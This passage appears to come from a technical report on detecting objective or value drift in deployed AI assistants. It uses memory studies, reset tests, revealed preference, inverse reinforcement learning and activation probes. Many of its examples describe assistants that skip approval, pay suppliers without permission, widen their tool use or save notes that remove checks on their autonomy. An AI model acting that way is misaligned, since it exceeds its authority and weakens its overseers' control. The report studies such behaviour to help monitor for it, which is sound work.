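Stronger models than any in these experiments, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, have since come out. The improvement from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.1 shows how quickly such results can go out of date, so a company should repeat the tests on the model it uses.

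### Drift need not grow steadily

A monitor that waits for a gradual decline may miss drift that starts early. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of real coding sessions at several points, asked each copy a question and then discarded it, so the questions could not affect the session. They asked the same questions after meaningless text of similar length. On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3 that rated how closely their answers matched their usual assistant persona. For example, they named a favourite programming language instead of denying that they had preferences. The change often appeared by the first measurement and persisted after the software had compressed the history. Content from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the particular history was not the cause. Ding and colleagues measured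 how the models spoke and don't assume that anything deeper had changed.

Other studies found different patterns. In *Drift No More?* (2025), models' divergence from a reference fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing without limit. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) recorded drift in 160 of 449 sessions with older adults. Drift was usually rare at the start of a session and most common late in the middle. It peaked at about 30% of replies in memory check-ins but never exceeded 6% in conversations about the person's past, so the mix of sessions matters here too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes sudden breakdowns among agents in a simulated vending business, with no clear link to how full the agents' memory was.

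An agent's activities during a session can also change its views and actions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after various activities. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral and safety questions and 40.6% of the related actions. After researching political topics, where nobody tried to persuade it, it changed 1.7% of its stated positions and 9.9% of its actions. Because stated positions and actions can change by such different amounts, asking an agent about its beliefs is a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

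### Preferences that turn into standing instructions

Saved memory can carry a change from one job to the next. Suppose an employee tells an assistant to stop checking with her about lunch orders, and it saves the note "prefers no confirmations". Months later, it pays a supplier for her without asking. She never gave permission for that, but the note omits that she was talking about lunch orders.

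In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error in 105 invented work tasks. They gave each agent memories of a user's private habits, such as impatience or thrift, that were irrelevant to the task. They then counted how often important settings in the agent's tool calls became worse, for example by making a data check quicker but less thorough. Across eight models, 38–83% of the settings became worse with these memories, compared with 5–12% with neutral ones. When common memory systems saved a preference, they often left out its personal context and stored it as a general instruction.

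These figures are a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised the tasks to produce as much drift as possible. When they gave the agent memories written for a different task, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

The agent can also write the harmful notes itself during ordinary work. Xu and colleagues held simulated 24-turn conversations with the agent OpenClaw, using four models, and scored the changes to its saved files. A change scored higher if it weakened confirmation requirements, widened tool use or removed checks on the agent's autonomy. Routine conversations scored about as high as those in which the researchers had planted a harmful instruction. The score measures what the agent saved, so it doesn't show how often the agent later acted on it. Xu and colleagues also built a tool that reviews each file change and reverses dangerous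 ones. It brought the score close to zero but also rejected many harmless changes.

### Tracing a change to one memory

If the assistant has thousands of notes, the company needs to know which one caused a change. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests each memory by restoring the agent to its state just before an action and running it twice. One run uses the original memories, and the other uses a version in which a language model has rewritten a single memory to remove the suspect instruction but keep the harmless facts. Everything else, including the tools and the random seed, stays the same.

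The researchers first compare the agent's next action in the two runs, looking for a different tool, different details such as the recipient of a payment, or different steps. They then let both runs finish and check whether the rewrite prevented an attack or a rule violation, or rescued a failed task. They repeat each comparison three times and take a majority vote on each result.

Doing this for every memory would be too slow during live work, so DriftGuard trains a model on the results to predict which memories are dangerous before the agent acts. On three benchmarks, it detected about half to three quarters of the harmful memories at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the harmless ones. General-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 5, did worse. But harmful memories were rare. If 4% of memories are harmful and the detector catches 55% of them at that threshold, about four in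 five flagged memories will be harmless.

The benchmarks tested DriftGuard on memories that attackers had planted, and it may do worse on habits that build up during ordinary work. Testing one memory at a time can also miss memories that have the same effect. If two notes both discourage the assistant from asking for approval, rewriting either one alone may change nothing, because the other still discourages it. The company could group similar notes and rewrite the whole group at once.

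### The reset test

A broader test asks whether history is responsible at all. The company makes a copy of the assistant with the same weights, instructions and tools, clears the copy's history, and gives both the same tasks. Let r_now be the current assistant's rate of asking for approval, r_clear the rate after clearing, and r_old the rate the reference assistant would have on these tasks. The change then splits into two parts:

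r_now − r_old = (r_now − r_clear) + (r_clear − r_old)

The first part is the effect of the current history, and the second is everything else. In the example, r_old is 60% and r_now is 35%:

| Rate after clearing | Due to history | Due to anything else | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (full return) | −25 points | 0 | Which notes or conversations caused it |
| 48% (partial return) | −13 points | −12 points | Leftover history, then other changes |
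| 35% (no return) | 0 | −25 points | Weights, settings and software |

With 200 tasks in each condition, the standard error of each part is about 5 points, so a smaller test could easily fail to distinguish a partial return from a full one.

Asking an assistant to forget earlier pressure does not reliably undo its effect. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly insist on a wrong answer to factual questions, then tried to restore the model's original behaviour. The test paired seven small open-weight models with two sets of questions, giving 14 combinations. Telling the model to disregard the claim, or having the user retract it, worked in only two or three combinations. A neutral summary of the conversation worked in 11, and deleting the history worked in all 14. Deletion is almost guaranteed to work, because a model with the same weights and the same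 input has the same probabilities as before.

If the assistant's earlier behavior returns fully, the cause was in its history. The model itself never changed, but if we count the history as part of the agent, then the agent did change and the company has restored it. The model can still be influenced in the same way, and the same work may produce the same notes again.

If the assistant only partly returns to its earlier behavior, some of the history may have survived. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) notes that conclusions can outlast the information behind them. The company might delete the note about confirmations but keep a payment plan that the assistant wrote while following it. Customer records, draft files and messages to other agents can also preserve the note's influence. The company should clear or restore these too before it attributes the rest of the change to the model.

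If clearing the copy's current history doesn't restore the earlier behavior, that is evidence that something else has changed, such as the weights, the settings or the surrounding software. But the reference assistant may also have had useful notes, such as a reminder to ask about new suppliers, that clearing the history wouldn't bring back. The company can check by giving the copy the notes from the reference period.

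Clearing too much can produce a false return to the earlier behavior. If the copy has no record that a manager approved a supplier last week, it will request approval again, and its caution will look restored. The company should keep such approvals and facts and remove only what shouldn't affect the decision. It should also run a copy with neutral notes of the same length, as Dabas and colleagues did, to find out whether the content of the notes matters or only their presence.

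The company can also run the test in reverse by giving the current notes to the reference version of the assistant. If that version also stops asking, the notes are enough to cause the change. If it keeps asking while the current version doesn't, the newer model is more susceptible to the notes, and clearing them wouldn't fix that.

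## Inferring whether the objective itself changed

Suppose the company has adjusted for the mix of tasks, run both versions on the same work and cleared the saved notes, and the assistant still asks for approval on 35% of sensitive tasks instead of 60%. Its policy has changed, but its objective may not have, because an agent's actions also depend on its abilities, its beliefs and the time and effort each option takes. An employee who stopped asking for approval might have stopped caring about the rules, but might also have misread a memo, learned to recognise safe payments, or given up on an approval form that takes an hour to fill in.

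### Rival causes and what each predicts

| Cause | How it could reduce asking | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ability | The assistant recognises safe payments without help | Managers would have approved nearly all the payments it no longer asks about | Have managers review a sample of them |
| Worse ability | It fails to notice that a payment is sensitive | It makes the same mistakes when sorting payments is its only job | Have it sort payments and do nothing else |
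| Different beliefs | It thinks refunds no longer need approval | Asking returns once it has the right information | State the rule and the facts in the request |
| Different costs or options | A new approval tool takes ten times as long | Asking returns when the cost falls again | Give it the old tool |
| Failure to act on what it knows | It recognises that a payment needs approval, then pays | Its choices in the same context are erratic | Repeat the same task many times |
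| Changed objective | It gives more weight to finishing quickly | The same trade-off shifts in unrelated work, even with equal ability, information and costs | Offer a quick route and an authorised one in several kinds of work |

If the assistant now cares more about speed, it should also skip checks when it updates customer records or writes to suppliers, whereas a misread refund rule would affect only refunds. Skipped checks across many kinds of work are evidence of a changed objective but not proof, since a broad belief, such as that managers have become impatient, could have the same effect. The company should compare the two versions of the assistant within each kind of work, because Trhlik and colleagues found that even an unchanged model makes different trade-offs between outcomes in different jobs.

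### Separating ability from effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use the abilities they have. Their measure is

GD = (achieved − random) / (achievable − random)

Here "achieved" is the model's average score on a task, "random" is the score from choosing actions at random, and "achievable" is the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities. To estimate the achievable score, the researchers tested each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and could measure the blocks only imprecisely. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated the height of one block when that was its only job. They then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy.

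Most of the eight models, all available by spring 2025, did not fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

The company could apply the same measure to a set of payments, half of which need approval, so that random choices would be right 50% of the time:

| | Old assistant | Current assistant, ability intact | Current assistant, ability lost |
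|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when it only sorts payments | 95% | 95% | 61% |
| Correct when it carries out whole jobs | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| GD | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Both versions of the current assistant handle 60% of payments correctly in real jobs, but only the one with a GD of 0.22 is capable of doing better. A low GD doesn't show what, if anything, the assistant pursued instead. The rest of the job may have distracted it.

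### Separating beliefs from objectives

A change in beliefs can have exactly the same effect as a change in objective. Suppose that skipping approval is worth 1 to the assistant if the payment didn't need it and −L if it did, and that asking is worth 0. If the assistant thinks there is a probability q that the payment needs approval, the expected value of skipping is

(1 − q) − qL

This is 0.4 both when q = 10% and L = 5 and when q = 30% and L = 1. A careful assistant that thinks the payment is probably fine will therefore act like a careless one that has doubts.

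The company can tell the careful assistant from the careless one by giving both the same information. If it tells them that 20% of such payments need approval, skipping the request is worth −0.2 to the careful assistant and 0.6 to the careless one, so only the careful one will ask. Telling them that the payment certainly needs approval would be less informative, because both would ask. The test works only if the assistant believes what it is told.

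Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure beliefs and values separately. They had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b fetch a key and reach a goal in a small grid. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activity, a kind of evidence that the next section covers, and its values from its choices. They then split the expected loss from each action in two:

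Δ = R + I

R is the value the model lost by not taking the best action given its beliefs, and I is the value it would have gained from accurate information about its situation. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning before acting reduced R from 0.467 to 0.268, while I rose from 0.214 to 0.314. After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise.

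In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. Someone who saw only the move might infer that the model had a false belief or a strange goal. But the estimated values were rough. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2% of the model's choices in unseen situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

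### Testing for one stable preference

Economists have long had to distinguish changes in costs from changes in preferences. If someone buys less of something, its price may have risen or they may like it less. To tell which, economists look at what the person could have bought but didn't, a test they call revealed preference.

Suppose a coding agent has 10 hours of computing time a week to divide between new features and tests. At first a feature takes 1 hour and a test takes 2. Later, after a change of tools, a feature takes 2 hours and a test takes 1. The table shows two possible agents:

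| Agent | Hours per feature and per test | Its choice | Cost of that choice | Cost of its choice in the other period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 and 2 | 4 features, 3 tests | 10 | 11 |
| Steady | 2 and 1 | 3 features, 4 tests | 10 | 11 |
| Contradictory | 1 and 2 | 2 features, 4 tests | 10 | 8 |
| Contradictory | 2 and 1 | 4 features, 2 tests | 10 | 8 |

A single preference for a balance of features and tests explains the steady agent's choices in both periods. In each period, the choice it made in the other period would have taken 11 hours, which it didn't have. Because it wrote more tests in the second period, a monitor might still report that it had become more careful.

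No single preference explains the contradictory agent's choices if it always prefers more features and tests to fewer. In the first period, it could have produced 4 features and 2 tests in 8 hours, leaving 2 hours for more. It chose 2 features and 4 tests instead, so it must have preferred them. In the second period, it chose 4 features and 2 tests, although 2 features and 4 tests would then have taken only 8 hours.

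*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) sets out the general rule, called the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If someone's choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that they prefer x to y, they should never choose y when x would have cost less. Choices that obey GARP are exactly those that a single stable preference could produce.

### Passing and failing the test

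Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent's preference stayed the same. The steady agent may have liked features more in the first period and tests more in the second, and the change in how long each takes would hide this. A larger budget can also make the test less able to detect a change in preference. If the contradictory agent had 20 hours in the second period and chose 8 features and 4 tests, it would pass, because that choice would have taken 16 hours in the first period, when it had only 10.

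To make the test stronger, the company can give the agent just enough time to repeat its old choice at the new hours per task. For the contradictory agent, 2 features and 4 tests would now take 8 hours. If it gets exactly that long and shifts towards features, say to 3 features and 2 tests, it fails, because that combination would have taken only 7 hours in the first period, when it chose 2 features and 4 tests instead.

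Failing doesn't prove that an agent's preference changed either, because the agent may have made a mistake. Analysts commonly measure the size of a violation by the share of its budget the agent would have to be wasting for its choices to fit one preference. For the contradictory agent, this is 20%, since its other choice needed only 8 of the 10 hours. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* notes that analysts can calculate this waste from what they observe, but they can't observe a change in preferences.

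People often fail the exact test. In data that *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyses, only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied GARP across 50 budgets. Language models can do much better on simple versions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, where 1 means no waste, with only two goods and relatively few budgets. The same review cites evidence that giving models a role, such as "economist", substantially reduces their consistency. A company that changed its assistant's role description between two tests could therefore produce violations without changing the model.

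Irrelevant details can still affect an agent whose choices are consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that several models rarely chose in cycles, but it treats this separately from ignoring features that make no economic difference. The company should therefore keep the wording and layout of the choices the same in both periods. It also has to decide what counts as a price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that tests of language models often use the prompt in place of the explicit budget that the theory assumes. Computing time or a fixed number of tool calls is closer to a real budget.

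### Did smokers respond to prices or change their tastes?

*Prices versus preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues, 2015) uses revealed preference to study why tobacco consumption fell in Britain between 1980 and 2000. Tobacco had become much more expensive relative to other goods, but people had also learned more about its dangers. The data come from every second year of a survey of about 7,000 households a year. The study follows people who were 25 to 35 in 1980, grouped by education and by whether they were light, moderate or heavy smokers.

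In their model, the value a person gets in year t from a set of purchases q is

u_t(q) = v(q) + α_t q₁

The function v represents a lasting preference over all goods, q₁ is the amount of tobacco, and α_t is the change in the taste for tobacco. If α_t could be 0 in every year, prices and budgets alone would explain the purchases. When they couldn't, the researchers minimised the sum of the squared α_t to find the smallest changes in taste that would explain them. They also adjusted the budgets as described above, so that rising incomes would not hide a change in taste.

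Prices alone could not explain the fall in tobacco use in any group. Among light and moderate smokers, the more educated moved away from tobacco significantly more than the less educated. Among heavy smokers, the difference between education groups was not significant, and in several years the less educated showed no significant change in taste. The survey didn't follow the same individuals over time, so the results depend on the assumption that changes in taste did not alter people's ranking from lightest to heaviest smoker.

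"Taste" here includes beliefs, which is a difficulty for a monitor. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45% to 83% among the more educated and from 40% to 72% among the less educated. Someone who gave up smoking for this reason may have wanted good health all along. The method can separate a change in prices from a change in the person, but not a new belief from a new objective, so the company would still have to give both versions of its assistant the same information.

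Adams and colleagues also proved that a changing taste for a single good can explain any set of purchases, as long as the person buys a different amount of that good each time. A changed objective will therefore nearly always fit an agent's behavior. That explanation is credible only if it fits better than an unchanged objective by enough to make up for its extra flexibility.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

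Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out an agent's objective from its actions. The objective takes the form of a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and the method looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour sensible. A common assumption is that the agent usually, but not always, picks the better action:

π(a|s) = exp[c Q(s, a)] / Σ_b exp[c Q(s, b)]

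Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, the sum runs over all available actions b, and c measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. If c is 0, the agent acts at random.

This formula gives a simple check of whether a change is coherent. If the assistant's new objective makes asking for approval less attractive by the same amount everywhere, the log odds of asking should fall by the same amount on every kind of task. In case B from the discussion of simple detectors, the rate of asking fell from 60% to 35% on sensitive tasks and from 10% to 5% on routine ones, which lowered the log odds by 1.02 and 0.75. With the number of tasks in that example, the two falls differ by only about one standard error, so a single change in the objective that makes asking less attractive could explain both. A slower approval tool could also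 explain them, so the company would have to rule that out separately.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models by comparing a model's answers before and after training on human feedback. For the same prompt x, the reward that explains the change is

r(x, a) = ln[π₁(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] + a constant for each prompt

In other words, answers that became more common must have earned more reward. In tests where the researchers knew the true reward, their reconstruction correlated with it at 0.89 or higher. A company could use the same method to summarise how its assistant's behaviour has changed. But the formula turns any change in policy into a reward, even a change caused by a lost ability. Beigi and colleagues knew that training had pushed their models towards a reward, whereas the company is trying to find out whether something similar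 happened to its assistant.

### Why one environment is not enough

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a place x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like another place, y, but less than x, so that it passes through y only when this doesn't lengthen the trip. Both reward functions fit its behaviour perfectly, and watching it for longer in the same maze wouldn't show which one is right.

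Moving the walls does help, because each new maze narrows the range of values y could have relative to x. In one maze, the agent's path shows that it values y. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 20%, y must be worth more than about 21% of x (0.8 to the power of 7). If the agent still prefers x when x is 6 steps away and y is 4, y must be worth less than 64% of x.

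An experimenter who could build any environment would need surprisingly few to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first has the agent choose between pairs of places, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best and the worst place. It then has the agent choose between each remaining place and a gamble on the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds. For 100 places and a precision of 1%, this takes about 21 environments. But with one maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the reward of at least one place by more than 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

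Some ambiguity about the reward always remains. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so this ambiguity is harmless. Another kind could matter later. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of environments can determine the full reward if part of the situation evolves independently of the agent. For example, an assistant that would like the company's share price to rise acts like one that doesn't care, as long as neither can affect the price. If the first assistant gets a tool that can affect it, its behaviour may change although its objective hasn't.

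### New work as a source of evidence

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a machine that has to learn what a person wants over a series of tasks. They split the person's reward into two parts:

Y = θ + R

R is the goal of the current task, such as parking a car, and θ is what the person cares about in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The machine knows R but has to learn θ. If the tasks are all similar, it learns little about θ but rarely makes mistakes. It is more likely to make a mistake on an unfamiliar task, and it learns more about θ when it does. For a θ with d components, the researchers' method makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where ε is the largest loss the person will tolerate.

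The company is in this position with the roles reversed. R is the employee's request, and θ is what the assistant cares about across requests. New work makes it harder to tell whether the assistant has changed, because the company has no earlier behaviour to compare it with. But new work also provides evidence about θ that familiar work can't. For example, if an assistant has only ever made payments with an audit trail, the company can't tell from those payments how it would act without one.

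The company should therefore use tasks with a precedent to check whether the policy changed, and tasks without one to help infer the assistant's objective. It can also create informative tasks. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose each new environment so that a policy based on current estimates of the reward would do as badly as possible there. In their example, an agent in a single maze visits only the nearest of three goals, but a sequence of well-chosen mazes reveals all three. For the assistant, a good test would be a payment on which "stay within authority" and "finish quickly" lead to different actions.

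### What behaviour cannot settle

All these methods assume something about how well the agent pursues its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on this assumption. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

π = p(R)

Without an assumption about p, which describes how the agent turns a reward into a policy, any reward is compatible with any policy. An assistant that pays suppliers correctly may want to pay them correctly and be good at it. It may also want to pay them incorrectly and be so bad at it that it always pays them correctly. The second explanation is absurd, but both fit every observation in every environment.

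Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simpler explanation doesn't work. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the description, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as one in which the agent has no objective and just follows its policy. People rule these out because they already share assumptions about what agents are like. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity and wrong assumptions from inverse reinforcement learning, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

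For a monitor, the old policy is p₀(R₀) and the current one is p₁(R₁). A change in either the planner or the reward could explain the difference. If the company assumes that the planner hasn't changed, it also assumes that the assistant's abilities haven't changed. Tests of ability, like the sorting test above, support that assumption but can't prove it, because they also rely on behaviour. For example, an assistant that deliberately sorted payments badly would seem to have lost the ability to sort them.

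The planner may also change because the agent is still learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recovers a fixed reward from an agent whose policy changes as it learns, but the method requires knowing the agent's learning rule and step size. A company whose assistant learns from saved notes knows neither, so it can't easily tell whether the assistant is steadily improving at its old objective or gradually moving towards a new one.

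### Weighing one objective against two

With these assumptions stated, the company can compare two explanations of its data D: the assistant had one objective throughout, or its objective changed at time t. By Bayes' rule,

P(changed at t | D) / P(one objective | D) = [P(changed at t) / P(one objective)] × [P(D | changed at t) / P(D | one objective)]

The first ratio on the right is how plausible a change in the objective was before looking at the data. It should be higher if the company has just switched to a new model and lower if the weights are the same. The second ratio is how much better a changed objective predicts the data than an unchanged one.

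To calculate the second ratio, let D_i be the assistant's behaviour on job i and E_i the circumstances of that job. Then

P(D | one objective) = Σ_R P(R) Π_i P(D_i | R, E_i)

P(D | changed at t) = Σ_R Σ_R′ P(R) P(R′|R) Π_{i<t} P(D_i | R, E_i) Π_{i≥t} P(D_i | R′, E_i)

The first line averages over all the objectives the assistant might have had. The second averages over pairs of objectives, R before the change and R′ after it. Each job has its own E_i, so new jobs don't count as evidence of a change if the same objective predicts the behaviour on both old and new ones.

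Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant's objective changed last month. It tests the assistant on payments where the assistant has the right information and has shown that it can recognise which ones need approval. The assistant would ask for approval on 60% of these payments under the old objective, and on 35% if it now valued speed more. If it asks on 7 of 20, that result is about 13 times as likely under the changed objective, and the probability of a change rises to only 11%. If it asks on 21 of 60, the result is about 2,000 times as likely, and the probability rises to 95%.

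Vague explanations get less support from the same data. If the company has no particular change in mind, and assumes that a changed objective could produce any rate of asking from 0% to 100% with equal likelihood, the 60 test results are about 310 times as probable if the objective changed as if it didn't, and the probability that it changed is 76%. If the company also doesn't know when the change happened, it must spread the prior probability over the possible dates.

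The result depends on which alternative explanation the company compares with a changed objective. An assistant that still has its old objective may also ask on 35% of the test payments if it believes they are exempt from the rules. The data would then favour neither explanation, however many tests the company ran. The company should therefore calculate the odds of a changed objective relative to each rival cause in the table above, and choose tests on which the competing explanations would lead to different behaviour.

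Researchers have developed several ways to infer rewards that change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles the ambiguity by favoring explanations with few switches. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites earlier work that first looks for change points and then infers a reward for each interval between them. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) infers goal switches within a single run, including in mice in a labyrinth and robots handling objects. Such switches are normal and not value drift. For example, an assistant that looks for an invoice and then pays it has changed only its immediate goal. To detect value drift, the company should look for changes in what normally stays the same across jobs.

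### When the goal was wrong from the start

The comparison between one objective and two can go wrong if the company assumes that the assistant's objective was good before the change. The assistant may have had a single unwanted objective all along, which the new conditions revealed.

*Goal Misgeneralization* applies its title term to a system that keeps the abilities it needs in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In one case, a language model was shown ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3", each of which required asking the user for the values of two unknowns. When it then had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering. The paper distinguishes this from lost ability, as when a navigating agent got stuck after researchers turned its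 view of the world upside down.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of change that reveals a proxy goal. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal, because it produces the same behaviour as "go to the cheese" in almost every training maze. A maze is distinguishing if a mouse that perfectly pursues the proxy can fall more than some amount C short of the best possible score on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of such mazes rises from α in training to β in deployment, as it might if the cheese started to appear anywhere in the maze.

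If α is small, training can easily miss the problem. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best possible average. If 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that fails completely in all of them loses at most 0.01 and passes. If 90% of the mazes in deployment are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same mouse can fall short by more than 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, in theory, training against the worst possible mazes would prevent this. In their experiments, current methods for such training helped but sometimes failed.

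The reference period has the same weakness as the training mazes. Suppose the assistant asks for approval on 60% of sensitive tasks that leave an audit trail and never asks on the others. In the reference period, 980 of 1,000 sensitive tasks left a trail, so it asked on 58.8% overall. A new payment tool leaves no trail, and now only 500 of 1,000 do, so the rate is 30%. The verdict depends on what the company logs:

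| How the monitor treats the audit trail | What it finds | What it concludes | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't log it | Asking fell from 58.8% to 30% | The objective may have drifted | The objective is the same |
| Logs it and holds it constant | No change in either group | Harmless new mix of work | The objective was never acceptable |

Both conclusions are wrong. The first monitor reports drift because it compares current behaviour with a reference period in which the intended and actual goals rarely led to different actions. The second correctly finds that the policy hasn't changed, but the shift is benign only if the objective was also acceptable, and it wasn't. The assistant now carries out 500 sensitive tasks a period without an audit trail or a request for approval, up from 20.

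The old log can help determine whether the objective changed. If the assistant had asked on 60% of sensitive tasks, whether or not they left a trail, the chance that it would ask on none of the 20 without a trail is about one in 90 million. Those 20 tasks show that it was already behaving this way during the reference period, but not why. It may have believed that such tasks were exempt. If the old log had contained no such tasks, the company would have had to run the old version of the assistant on some of the new ones.

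If the old version behaves the same way, restoring it won't help. The company also has to withdraw its approval of the reference period, at least for tasks without an audit trail. Otherwise the monitor will keep treating that behaviour as normal.

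## What internal activity and stated reasons add

When the assistant's behaviour doesn't show what caused a change, the company can also examine the model's internal activity and the reasoning it writes before it acts. Both can reveal a change that isn't visible in the assistant's actions. But both also vary with the work the assistant receives, so a monitor that doesn't adjust for context will raise the same kind of false alarm as one that only counts requests for approval.

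### How a monitor reads a trait

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the basic method with a model of three neurons. Researchers have the model process text about cats in various contexts and average each neuron's activation. The three averages define a direction in a three-dimensional space.

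For a trait such as caution, researchers usually compare two averages. Suppose the average is (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) when the instructions call for caution and (0.2, 0.1, −0.4) when they call for carelessness. The difference, (0.6, 0, 0.8), is the direction for caution. In general,

d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / |h̄⁺ − h̄⁻|

where h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the two averages, and dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. The reading for a new set of activations h is h · d, the sum of the products of matching numbers. For (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) it is 0.46, which lies between −0.20 for the average careless case and 0.80 for the average cautious one.

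Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how software can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can then monitor or suppress the trait without retraining the model. The method requires access to activations, so a company can use it on an open-weight model it runs itself, but not on a model it reaches only through a provider's API.

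### Readings that change with the conversation

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how close the model is to its usual assistant persona. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions for each character. They calculated each model's assistant axis by subtracting its average activations for fully played characters from the average for its normal answers.

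The axis affects behaviour as well as describing it. In two of the models, Lu and colleagues prevented activations from moving too far from the assistant end. This cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' scores on tests of ability.

The researchers also had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The readings stayed in the normal range during coding and writing, but moved far from it when users discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. The model's weights did not change. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the reading changed from one response to the next.

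Suppose the company runs an open-weight model, and employees start to confide in the assistant after a round of layoffs. The table shows how the average reading could fall with or without a change in the model:

| Period | Task requests | Personal conversations | Share of task requests | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 4 | 90% | 9.4 |
| New mix, same model | 10 | 4 | 60% | 7.6 |
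| Same mix, retrained model | 8.2 | 2.2 | 90% | 7.6 |

A monitor that tracked only the average could not distinguish the layoffs from the retraining. The fall might still deserve attention in both cases, because an assistant far from its usual persona may give an upset employee bad advice. In Lu and colleagues' tests, readings after one turn had a correlation of 0.39–0.52 with the rate of harmful responses on the next turn, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful responses.

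Changes in an agent's work can also make a detector less accurate. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that probes, simple classifiers that read activations, can degrade when the data change, even if the model does not. Standard probes fitted on one set of mathematics problems had an area under the curve of only 0.63 (guessing gives 0.5) on another set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long contexts and conversations with many turns, both common in agents' work.

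### The same measure on matched contexts

The adjustment for readings has the same form as the one for actions. If s₀(c) and s₁(c) are the old and current models' average readings in context c, the change due to the model is

Σ_c p₁(c) [s₁(c) − s₀(c)]

In the example, this is 0 after the layoffs and −1.8 after the retraining. The company can give both versions the same text from the log and read their activations before either one answers. Neither version has to call a tool, so this avoids replays that depart from the original job.

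If the company no longer has the old model but saved its readings, it can fit a second model to predict those readings from the user's request, then average the differences between the current readings and the predictions. With traffic as varied as Lu and colleagues' conversations, this would also remove more than half of the random variation. As before, the company should use only the request that started each job.

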